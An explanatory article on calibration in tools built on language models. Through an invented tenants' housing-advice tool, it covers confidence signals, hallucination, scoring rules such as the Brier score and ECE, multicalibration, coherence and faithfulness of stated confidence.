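# Calibration as a design goal for tools built on language models

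## Background: where confidence appears in a language model's answer

Calibration is the match between how confident a source of answers is and how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Statisticians have studied calibration for decades, in weather forecasting among other fields. People who build tools on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also adopt it as a design goal. This goal differs from correctness, because a tool that answers nearly every question correctly may give no sign of which answers are wrong, while one that makes more mistakes may mark most of them as doubtful.

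To compare a tool's confidence with its record, one must first identify where the confidence appears. An LLM's answer can show confidence in more than one place. The level of confidence may differ between these places, and the user cannot see all of them.

### From question to answer

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The software usually picks among the plausible tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

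The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in a very large amount of text and slightly adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) after each prediction. This produces a base model, which only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, gives an example: a base model asked for the capital of Italy may reply with more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

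Those later stages, together called post-training, turn the predictor into an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction to LLMs for researchers, describes the usual order. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, still by next-token prediction. This teaches it to respond to instructions, but not which of two responses is better. So people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the LLM until high-scoring answers become more probable. Many developers now add a stage in which a program checks the answers, for instance by testing whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code runs. The model still produces one token at a time, but post-training has changed which tokens are probable.

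A tool adds ordinary software around the model. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic calls those who build on its platform "operators", as distinct from the users who type the questions. An operator writes standing instructions that the model receives along with each question. The operator often attaches a search function, which fetches relevant documents and gives the model passages from them. The operator also designs the screen, which may show links, labels or warnings that the model did not write.

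### A tool for tenants

A tenants' association might put an advice tool on its website. The tool answers questions from a fixed set of housing-law documents: the statute, the regulations under it and some official leaflets. A tenant types, "My landlord wants to put my rent up. How much notice do I have to get?" The software finds a few passages in the documents, combines them with the association's instructions ("answer only from these documents, in plain language") and the tenant's question, and passes the whole text to the model. The tenant then reads, "Your landlord must give you 60 days' written notice."

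The tool, the rule and all their figures below are invented, but people do build tools like this. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) describes a system for Ontario's tenancy statute that searches the law section by section and instructs the model to cite only what the search has found. It outputs a short answer with a citation, but no confidence figure. In New York, Sehgal and Liu (2025), in *Logical Lease Litigation*, combined an LLM with a program that applies explicitly coded legal rules. They promise users "free and highly accurate guidance", but a user who believes this promise of correctness still has no way to tell which answer to double-check.

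### Three signals in one answer

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) name three ways an LLM expresses confidence: the probabilities of its tokens, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. The tenant's answer can show all three.

Token probabilities come first, because they exist before there is any answer to read. When the text has reached "Your landlord must give you", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose "60" gets 0.58, "90" gets 0.38, and everything else shares the remaining 0.04. The software picks "60". Multiplying such probabilities along the answer gives the probability of the whole sequence,

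$$P(a_1 a_2 \ldots a_n \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}).$$

$q$ is the text the model received, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the $n$ tokens of the answer in order, so each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. If "60", "days'" and "written" have probabilities 0.58, 0.96 and 0.70, their joint probability is about 0.39. Long answers always get low probabilities this way, so researchers often take the $n$-th root, here about 0.73, to compare answers of different lengths.

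Neither number is the probability that the advice is correct. The 0.70 on "written" may only mean that the model could have gone straight to "notice", which would have been just as true. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) makes the general point that a model can strongly favor the right answer and still spread its probability over several replies, because that answer can be phrased well in several ways. Anyone who wants a confidence figure from token probabilities therefore has to decide which tokens express the claim. In this answer, the obvious candidate is the number of days.

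Verbalized confidence is the level of confidence a model writes out when asked. A writer for Plus, a mathematics magazine, asked ChatGPT for the capital of France and how sure it was. It answered "Paris" and "I am completely certain about this". The tenants' association could have its tool add such a statement to every answer, and the tenant might then read "I am 80% sure". The model produces that sentence like any other, by predicting tokens, and no step copies the 0.58 into it. Training may teach a model to write percentages that match its real chance of being right, but someone has to make sure that it does.

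The last signal is the wording of the answer. The tool stated flatly that the landlord "must give you 60 days' written notice". It could have written "probably 60 days, but I could not confirm this in the documents", or declined to answer with "The documents I have do not settle how much notice you are due." Words like "probably" are hedges, which linguists have studied since George Lakoff's work in the 1970s. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes from that literature the idea that a hedge lets a speaker show weaker commitment to the truth of a statement. On this view, a sentence without a hedge reads as full commitment. The tool's stated confidence is everything in its output that states or implies a degree of certainty, including percentages, coloured labels, hedges and bare assertions.

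The tenant sees the text and whatever the association's designers have put around it. Every LLM produces token probabilities automatically, but the 0.58 stays inside the software. Sometimes even the association cannot access it, because the scores behind the token probabilities are often hidden, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They add that people don't normally express doubt as a score from 0 to 100, which is one reason for their interest in hedges. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that any statement about a model's calibration should specify the signal it refers to, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. If a maker reports only that token probabilities are well calibrated, the tenant still cannot tell how far to trust the word "must".

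### Hallucination and abstention

If the correct period is 90 days, the answer is a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call hallucinations "confident, plausible falsehoods" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In their example, three popular chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a specific but wrong expansion.

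Some researchers call any factual error a hallucination. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for reserving the word for confident errors, and they describe a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis that the reader can consider. Their usage suits a discussion of calibration because it locates the fault in the mismatch between how certain an answer sounds and whether it is true. Under this definition, though, a maker could eliminate hallucinations by having the tool put "possibly" before every claim, and a tenant who plans around "possibly 60 days" would still be off by 30 days. Yona and colleagues also recognize that a model that hedges everything equally gives readers no signal.

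They also distinguish output that is false about the world from output that contradicts a text the model was given. A tool that works from documents can make either error. If the statute in the search results gives 90 days and the answer gives 60, the model has misreported its source. If the search returned an old leaflet that gives 60, the answer matches the leaflet but is wrong about the law.

Abstention means declining to answer all or part of a question because the evidence is too weak. Kalai and colleagues count both "I don't know" and a request for more context as abstentions. Partial abstention is often more useful than full abstention. For example, the tenants' tool might write that the landlord has to give written notice but leave out the number of days. A refusal on safety grounds is different from abstention, because a model that declines to help someone forge an eviction notice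 may have all the knowledge it needs.

### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

Whether the tool should abstain, search again or ask the tenant a question depends on why it is uncertain. Its search may have missed the relevant section of the law, leaving the model with whatever its pretraining text contained about rent law, much of it from other places. Researchers call this uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would remove it. The tenant's question may also be incomplete. Suppose the invented law requires 60 days' notice for a monthly tenancy and 90 for a yearly lease, and the tenant did not say which one applies. More legal knowledge would not fill that gap. Uncertainty that lies in the question or the data is usually called aleatoric.

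The token probabilities do not reveal which of the two is at work. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, write the probability of a reply, when the user's task is unclear, as an average over the tasks the user might have in mind, each weighted by how likely it is. The same arithmetic works for a missing fact. Say the model assigns 0.9 to "60" for a monthly tenancy and 0.1 for a yearly lease, and the wording of the question makes a monthly tenancy 60% likely. Then

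$$p(\text{“60”}) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58.$$

The figure is again 0.58, this time from a model that has learned both rules fairly well. A model that had the tenant's lease but only conflicting fragments of law could also arrive at 0.58.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense match each source of uncertainty to a response. For missing knowledge, the response is further training or better document search. For ambiguity, which they treat as irreducible, it is abstention. Kirchhof and colleagues object to the label "irreducible" because in a conversation the tool can ask the user for clarification. Once the tenant has replied "monthly", most of the uncertainty is gone. They conclude that the old division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty does not hold in chat, where what counts as reducible depends on whether anyone intends to ask another question. They prefer the term underspecification,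 meaning that the user has not supplied all the information or has not made the task clear. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same category and keeps it distinct from gaps in the model's knowledge.

For the tenants' tool, asking is better than abstaining, at least when the tenant has the answer. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the user may not have the missing information either, and that users lose interest in a tool that asks too many questions.

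Another way to tell the two sources apart is to clarify the question and measure the uncertainty again, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) does as a check. If the uncertainty falls a lot, the question was probably ambiguous. If the tenant has specified a monthly tenancy and the model is still split between 60 and 90, the uncertainty comes from what the model has learned or what the search has found.

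### Why a guess reads like a fact

Once the software has picked "60", nothing in the sentence "Your landlord must give you 60 days' written notice" shows that "90" had a probability of 0.38. The next tokens, "days' written notice", fit either number equally well. If the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, nearly four in ten tenants who type this question will read "90" in an otherwise identical sentence, with the same "must".

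Language models can state false facts fluently because of what they learn in pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text contains examples of fluent language but no labels marking statements as true or false. A model learns spelling and punctuation almost perfectly because they follow consistent patterns, but it can't infer a rare, arbitrary fact this way. The paper gives the example of an autocomplete system that has to continue "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" when the birthday of Kalai, one of the researchers, appears nowhere in its training text. The system has seen a vast number of similar sentences in which a date comes next, so it may well supply one, correctly spelled and punctuated.

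Readers are used to taking polished writing as a sign of care, but an LLM's answers are polished regardless of how well founded they are. *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, an OpenAI help page, warns that the model may express high confidence even in incorrect answers. The warning is accurate, but it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help a tenant dealing with a rent increase judge whether the particular answer they received is correct.

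## Calibration as a measurable property, and how it differs from accuracy

A single answer cannot show whether a tool is calibrated. Suppose the tenants' tool had added "I am 80% sure" to its answer of 60 days, and the correct period turned out to be 90. The mistake would not show that the 80% was miscalibrated, since a calibrated tool should get about one in five such answers wrong. To measure calibration, someone has to collect many answers, group them by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right.

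Write $c$ for the confidence the tool states, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The tool is calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence level $p$ that it uses,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, $\Pr(y = 1)$, and a tool can be calibrated at any accuracy. For example, a tool that answers 20% of questions correctly is perfectly calibrated if it assigns 20% confidence to each answer, while a tool that answers 95% correctly is miscalibrated if it always reports 100% confidence.

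### Scoring the weather forecast

Meteorologists worked out much of the measurement. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not game. Under the arbitrary scoring systems of the time, a forecaster might predict whatever would score well instead of what he expected to happen. Brier had forecasters state probabilities and averaged the squared gap between each probability and the outcome. For $N$ forecasts,

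$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Brier added the squared differences between the forecast probability and the outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so his score ran from 0 to 2. Today's version for yes-or-no outcomes counts only one of the two differences and runs from 0 (perfect) to 1.

To see why exaggeration doesn't pay, suppose the true chance of rain is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. The expected score is

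$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $p = q$, so the best strategy is to state one's real belief. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and developers have since based training rewards on such rules.

Brier also compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. A reliability diagram plots this kind of comparison, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and how often the event happened on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

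Brier thought forecasts needed more than calibration, because the most useful ones are near 0 and 1. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can be calibrated by forecasting 30% every day. In Brier's example of ten days, three of them rainy, doing this scores 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better, while the actual forecasts score 0.19.

### Three tools and 1,000 questions

An LLM tool can take the same shortcut. Imagine three versions of the tenants' tool, each answering 1,000 questions:

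- Tool A attaches 99% to every answer, and 900 answers are right.
- Tool B attaches 97% to 700 answers, of which 679 are right, and 57% to the other 300, of which 171 are right.
- Tool C attaches 85% to every answer, and 850 answers are right.

The most common summary of a reliability diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE). It divides the answers into $M$ groups, called bins, by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by the number of answers $n_m$ in the bin:

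$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Tool A has a single bin with a gap of $|0.90 - 0.99| = 0.09$, so its ECE is 0.09. Tool B's accuracy matches its stated confidence in both bins ($679/700 = 97\%$ and $171/300 = 57\%$), so its ECE is zero. Tool C's ECE is also zero.

The Brier scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{BS}_A &= 0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.99^2 = 0.0981,\\
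\mathrm{BS}_B &= 0.7 \times 0.97 \times 0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.57 \times 0.43 = 0.0939,\\
\mathrm{BS}_C &= 0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275.
\end{aligned}$$

The calculations for B and C are shorter because a calibrated group at confidence $p$ has an average squared gap of $p(1-p)$.

B and C have the same accuracy and the same ECE, but B's Brier score is clearly better because B has better discrimination, meaning that its confidence better separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Tool B has 850 correct and 150 wrong answers, which make 127,500 pairs. The correct answer has 97% confidence and the wrong one 57% in 679 × 129 = 87,591 of these pairs. Another 36,318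 pairs are ties, which contribute half that number, 18,159. The AUROC is therefore (87,591 + 18,159) / 127,500, or about 0.83. For A and C every pair is a tie, so both get 0.5, which is chance level.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how the Brier score combines these properties in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Let $n_k$ be the number of answers at confidence level $p_k$, $a_k$ the share of them that are correct, and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy. Then

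$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - p_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The reliability term measures calibration error, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is high when success rates differ widely between confidence levels.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
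|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Reliability | 0.0081 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0336 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0900 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| Brier score | 0.0981 | 0.0939 | 0.1275 |

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that replacing each confidence level with the success rate observed at that level improves the Brier score by exactly the reliability term. Tool A's maker could easily do this by changing the label from 99% to 90%, which would lower the score to 0.09. No relabelling would help tool C, because statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot add resolution, as Zhu and Ebert explain in a guide for weather forecasters.

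They also remark that the uncertainty term does not depend on the quality of a forecast, since it only reflects how variable the weather is. This does not hold for LLMs, because the event being forecast is that the tool's own answer is correct, so the term shrinks as the tool becomes more accurate. This is why the overconfident tool A gets a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated tool C. If tool A were relabelled at 90%, it would even score better than tool B, though it would still never flag a doubtful answer. A Brier score therefore cannot be used to compare the calibration of tools that differ in accuracy, and which tool serves tenants best also depends on how much errors harm them.

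Tool C's label is calibrated, so a tenant can learn from it that about 150 answers in 1,000 are wrong, but not which ones to doubt. Suppose the association has a volunteer who can check 300 answers. With tool B, the volunteer checks the answers labelled 57% and finds 129 of the 150 errors, whereas with tool C the volunteer has to pick 300 at random and finds about 45.

### What real models do

Some real models behave much like tool A. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six LLMs for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions of general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those, which would account for about 0.14 of its total ECE of 0.15. Gemini was right slightly more often than LLaMA-4-Maverick (78% against 76%) but was worse calibrated,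 with an ECE of 0.15 against 0.11. Its AUROC was also worse (0.79 against 0.84).

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a confidence signal closer to tool C. They tested small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, and compared two signals. One was the confidence label a model chose when asked, converted to a probability, and the other was how much ten sampled answers to the same question agreed. The stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068) because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy. But it had only half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147), so choosing between the signals by ECE alone would have meant picking the less informative one.

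Brier scores also need care as evidence of calibration, because they partly measure accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been in a particular place. They conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak, since Gemini and the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, had the same Brier score to three decimals, 0.103. The result from their human volunteer is stronger evidence. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer scored 0.105 with only 70.5% of answers right, against Gemini's 82.7%. The uncertainty terms at those accuracies are about 0.208 and 0.143, so the volunteer's confidence ratings lowered the score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by about 0.04. This means the volunteer was much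 better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Buyers rarely get any of these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration results. Most of the benchmarks in those reports already mark each answer right or wrong, so measuring calibration would only require adding a confidence score for each answer.

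### Calibrated overall, but not for every group

Tool B's 97% is an average over 700 answers. Suppose 70 of them went to tenants with yearly leases, and 14 of the 21 errors fell in that group. Those tenants would see 97% confidence on answers that were right only 80% of the time, while answers to everyone else would be right almost 99% of the time. The overconfidence in the first group cancels the underconfidence in the second, so the ECE remains zero.

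*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight model families in more than 100 languages and reports systematic differences in calibration between English and the rest. A tool checked only in English may therefore mislead tenants who write in Somali or Polish.

Multicalibration is the stricter property that calibration holds within every group in a chosen collection $\mathcal{G}$, even where the groups overlap:

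$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p,\; x \in g) = p \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G} \text{ and every } p,$$

where $x$ is the question. The idea comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which proves that an approximate version is achievable for any collection of sufficiently large groups. The basic method is repeated relabelling. A program finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by size, replaces the confidence there with the observed success rate, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. In the example, it would change 97% to 80% for tenants with yearly leases.

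Multicalibration guarantees calibration only within the groups its designers include. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, began with confidence scores already multicalibrated by topic. Among computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80%, the average confidence of 76.1% was close to the accuracy of 74.7%. They then split these answers by the reasoning the model had written before answering. The model was right 50.0% of the time when its reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% of the time otherwise, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% across four sets of questions, so here finer calibration also improved discrimination.

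If each question were its own group, multicalibration would require the stated confidence to equal the chance of being right on that question. No maker has the data for this. Nor can anyone demand calibration on every possible subset. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that on the subset of questions a model gets wrong, any confidence above zero is too high. Makers have to use groups they can identify before knowing the answers, such as those defined by type of tenancy or language. Choosing these groups is hard work, and Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, give this as one reason industry has made little use of multicalibration.

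Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If a new law prompts many questions that tool B answers less accurately, the 57% label may become wrong even if the tool hasn't changed. A maker's figure comes from a particular set of questions, so the association would need to check it again on its own tenants' questions.

### How the choice of bins changes the result

Tools A, B and C use one or two confidence levels, so their answers are easy to group. A tool that outputs 83.1%, 83.4% and 86.7% may use each value only once. The evaluator then has to combine nearby values, and the result depends on how they are grouped.

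Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a tool assigns 95% confidence to 500 answers and 85% to another 500, but is right on 85% of the first set and 95% of the second, so it is less accurate when it is more confident. With five equal bins, all 1,000 answers fall between 80% and 100%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 90%, and the ECE is zero. With ten bins, the two sets fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.10.

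Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If each bin holds one answer, its accuracy is either 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated tool seems to have large errors. With such bins, changing tool C's 85% labels by amounts too small to see, so that no two are identical, would raise its ECE from 0 to about 0.26. The problem is partly in how ECE is defined, not only in how it is estimated. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example in which a predictor assigns 50% to each of two cases and has an ECE of zero. Moving one prediction just below 50% and the other just above it raises the ECE to nearly one half.

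In practice, binning often distorts ECE only modestly. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applied five binning rules to the same confidence scores and got ECEs from 0.133 to 0.156. Two corrected versions of the scores had lower ECEs under every rule and always ranked in the same order. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) compared ordinary ECE with a smoothed version that has no jumps and found nearly identical results on standard image-recognition tests. But for a classifier that reads the model's internal state, Ghosh and colleagues got an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two tools may therefore be due more to the choice of bins than to the tools themselves.

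*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a low ECE can also mislead when accuracy is high, because uniformly high confidence is then enough to produce one. If tool A answered 985 of the 1,000 questions correctly, its ECE would be 0.005, but its labels would still be useless for finding the 15 errors.

A maker can avoid the binning problem by showing only a few labels and publishing how often answers with each label were correct. These rates still have sampling error. If 57% of 300 answers were correct, the true success rate could easily be five or six percentage points higher or lower.

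### Long answers with many claims

All of these measures need one confidence value and one verdict per item, but real answers often contain several claims. The tenants' tool might write that the notice must be in writing, that it must come 60 days ahead, that the landlord may raise the rent only once a year, and that the tenant can appeal to a tribunal. If the second claim is false and the others are true, neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes the whole answer.

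A percentage on such an answer is also ambiguous. If each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true, and the chances are independent, the probability that all four are true is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. The tool could correctly display either number, but the tenant needs to know which one is shown. Neither number would show that the number of days is the part most likely to be wrong.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) scores each claim in an answer separately. An LLM splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own. Each claim gets a confidence score based on a check of the claim, how often it recurs when the model answers the question again, or both. A final step adjusts the scores to match the success rates on a set of practice questions. An evaluator can then compute ECE, Brier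 score and AUROC over the claims, as before.

On trivia questions, scoring GPT-4o's answers claim by claim gave an ECE of 0.006, against 0.096 for a standard adjustment of whole-answer confidence. However, the AUROC was lower (0.62 against 0.77) and the Brier score was worse (0.208 against 0.165), so calibration improved but discrimination declined. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the ECE for the claim-by-claim method rose to 0.412, against 0.118 for the standard adjustment. GPT-4o made false claims fluently and with high confidence, and checks that relied on the model's own confidence failed to catch them.

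Counting claims also has limits. If the tool misreads the type of tenancy, several claims fail together, so 4,000 claims from 1,000 answers provide less evidence than 4,000 independent tests would. The count also doesn't include omissions, and an answer made up entirely of true claims can mislead a tenant by leaving out an exception. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard defining confidence and correctness for free-form text as an open problem.

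### Calibrated but inconsistent

Tool C picks tokens partly at random, so two tenants who ask it the same question may get different answers. One may read "60 days" and the other "90 days", each with 85% confidence. Only one of the answers can be right, so the two probabilities should add up to at most 100%. They add up to 170%, even though tool C is perfectly calibrated over its 1,000 answers.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Suppose someone treats tool C's figures as fair prices for bets, and pays 85 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the answer is 60 days and another 85 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is 90. The tickets cost $1.70 and pay at most $1 in total, so the buyer loses at least 70 cents whatever the law turns out to be. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. According to a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, probabilities are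 safe from every Dutch book exactly when they are coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies this theorem to LLMs.

Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen reasoning model for several kinds of incoherence. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions and asked the model how confident it was in each answer. The confidences in the different answers to one question should sum to 1, but the sum was off by about 5 on average, which is the error that would result if the model were nearly certain of six incompatible answers.

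Another test used questions that take two steps. For example, finding how much notice a tenant is due requires identifying the type of tenancy and then the notice period for that type. Supplying the first result should never lower confidence, because anyone who can complete both steps can complete the second. Here Matta and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among 16 sampled answers, and it fell on 31% of the questions when the first result was supplied. Chance variation between samples probably explains some of these cases. They also acknowledge that agreement between samples may not accurately measure what the model believes.

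The researchers conclude that calibration is independent of coherence. Tool C shows that this is true logically, but their experiments support it less clearly. The stated confidences that failed to sum to 1 were also very badly calibrated, so they don't show that incoherent confidences can be well calibrated. And when the researchers had a smaller model reason step by step, calibration and coherence improved together. Its calibration error fell by 22%, and its violations of the product rule for combining two steps fell by 41%.

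Coherence is still worth testing separately, partly because the test requires no answer key. The tenants' association could put the same question to its tool twenty times and add up the confidences without consulting a lawyer. Coherence may also respond to different training. Matta and colleagues report in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (ICML 2026) that penalizing a model for Dutch books improved coherence more than training it on the Brier score did. But a coherent tool can be consistently wrong. If the law requires 90 days and the tool always gives 99% to "60 days" and 1% to "90 days", no bettor can build a Dutch book against it, but it misleads every tenant who asks.

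## What it means for confidence to match the evidence

Calibration is measured over many answers, but a tenant who reads "60 days, and I am 80% sure" wants to know about one claim. The 80% could match at least three things. It matches the tool's record if 80% of the answers with this label are right, which is calibration. It matches the model's internal uncertainty if the model, asked the same question many times, would answer "60 days" about 80% of the time. Researchers call this match faithfulness. Finally, it could match the strength of the evidence, meaning how strongly the documents the tool consulted support this claim.

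### One match without the others

Tool C labels every answer 85%, which matches its overall record but doesn't reflect how the evidence varies between answers. If asked repeatedly, the model would give the same answer to some questions every time and change its answer to others. Some answers repeat the statute word for word, while others rest on a vague leaflet.

Suppose a model has learned a 60-day rule from another country's law. It answers "60 days" in all 20 samples and states it flatly, so its wording accurately reflects how consistent its answers are. But the statute in the search results specifies 90 days, so all 20 answers are wrong.

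Confidence can also fit the evidence alone. Say a lawyer has programmed the software to attach "95%" whenever a section of the current statute settles the question. A court struck that section down yesterday, so every answer that relies on it is wrong. The model also misreads the section in half of its samples, so the 95% doesn't reflect its internal state either. Yet the label fits the documents the tool had. (It does not fit all the evidence in existence, which includes yesterday's judgment.)

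One correct answer does not show that the confidence behind it was justified. Suppose the law does require 60 days, and the tool gives that answer without qualification, although its search found nothing and the model gave "60" a probability of 0.58. A benchmark that marks answers only as right or wrong gives it full credit. But if the model's probabilities are calibrated, about 42 of the next 100 such guesses will be wrong, and the tool will word them just as confidently.

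An outdated source causes a different problem. If the model copies "60 days" from a 2019 leaflet in every sample, the answer is faithful to its source and would pass a citation check, even if the law now requires 90. The leaflet is fair evidence on its own, but weak if the tool also found a notice that the act has been amended. The tool could write "A 2019 leaflet gives 60 days", which is true whatever the law now requires, and express doubt only about whether the rule still applies.

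### Measuring faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva started this line of work in 2024 with *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses their measure. It splits a response $R$ to a question $Q$ into $N$ assertions $A_1$ to $A_N$ and compares two numbers for each:

$$F_M(Q,R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}_M(A_n)\bigr|.$$

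Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is decisiveness, or how sure the wording sounds, and $\mathrm{conf}_M$ is the internal confidence of model $M$. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) defines that confidence as the share of further answers sampled from the model that do not contradict the assertion. Researchers usually score decisiveness by having another LLM imitate human readers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between such a judge's scores and human ratings on short answers.

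For example, the tenants' tool might assert that notice must be in writing (confidence 0.98) and that it must be given 60 days ahead (confidence 0.58). If it states both flatly, the score is $1 - (0.02 + 0.42)/2 = 0.78$. If it writes "probably 60 days", and readers take "probably" to mean 0.7, the score rises to 0.93. This score doesn't require an answer key, unlike calibration, which, as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) notes, compares confidence with an outside judgment of what is true.

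A plain average of these scores is misleadingly high for models that are nearly always sure. A model with internal confidence of 1 on 90% of its assertions and 0.2 on the rest would score 0.92 by stating everything with certainty. Researchers therefore average over the range of confidence levels, so that rare levels count as much as common ones. On this score, called conditional mean faithful generation, a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Yona and colleagues report that the best current models typically get between 0.5 and 0.7, which they interpret as weak alignment. Even this interpretation may be generous, because a model that worded every claim as 50% likely would get 0.75 if confidence levels covered the whole range from 0 to 1, though its wording would carry no information.

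In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge political statements that fact-checkers had already rated. GPT-4's explanations often sounded assertive when its internal certainty was low.

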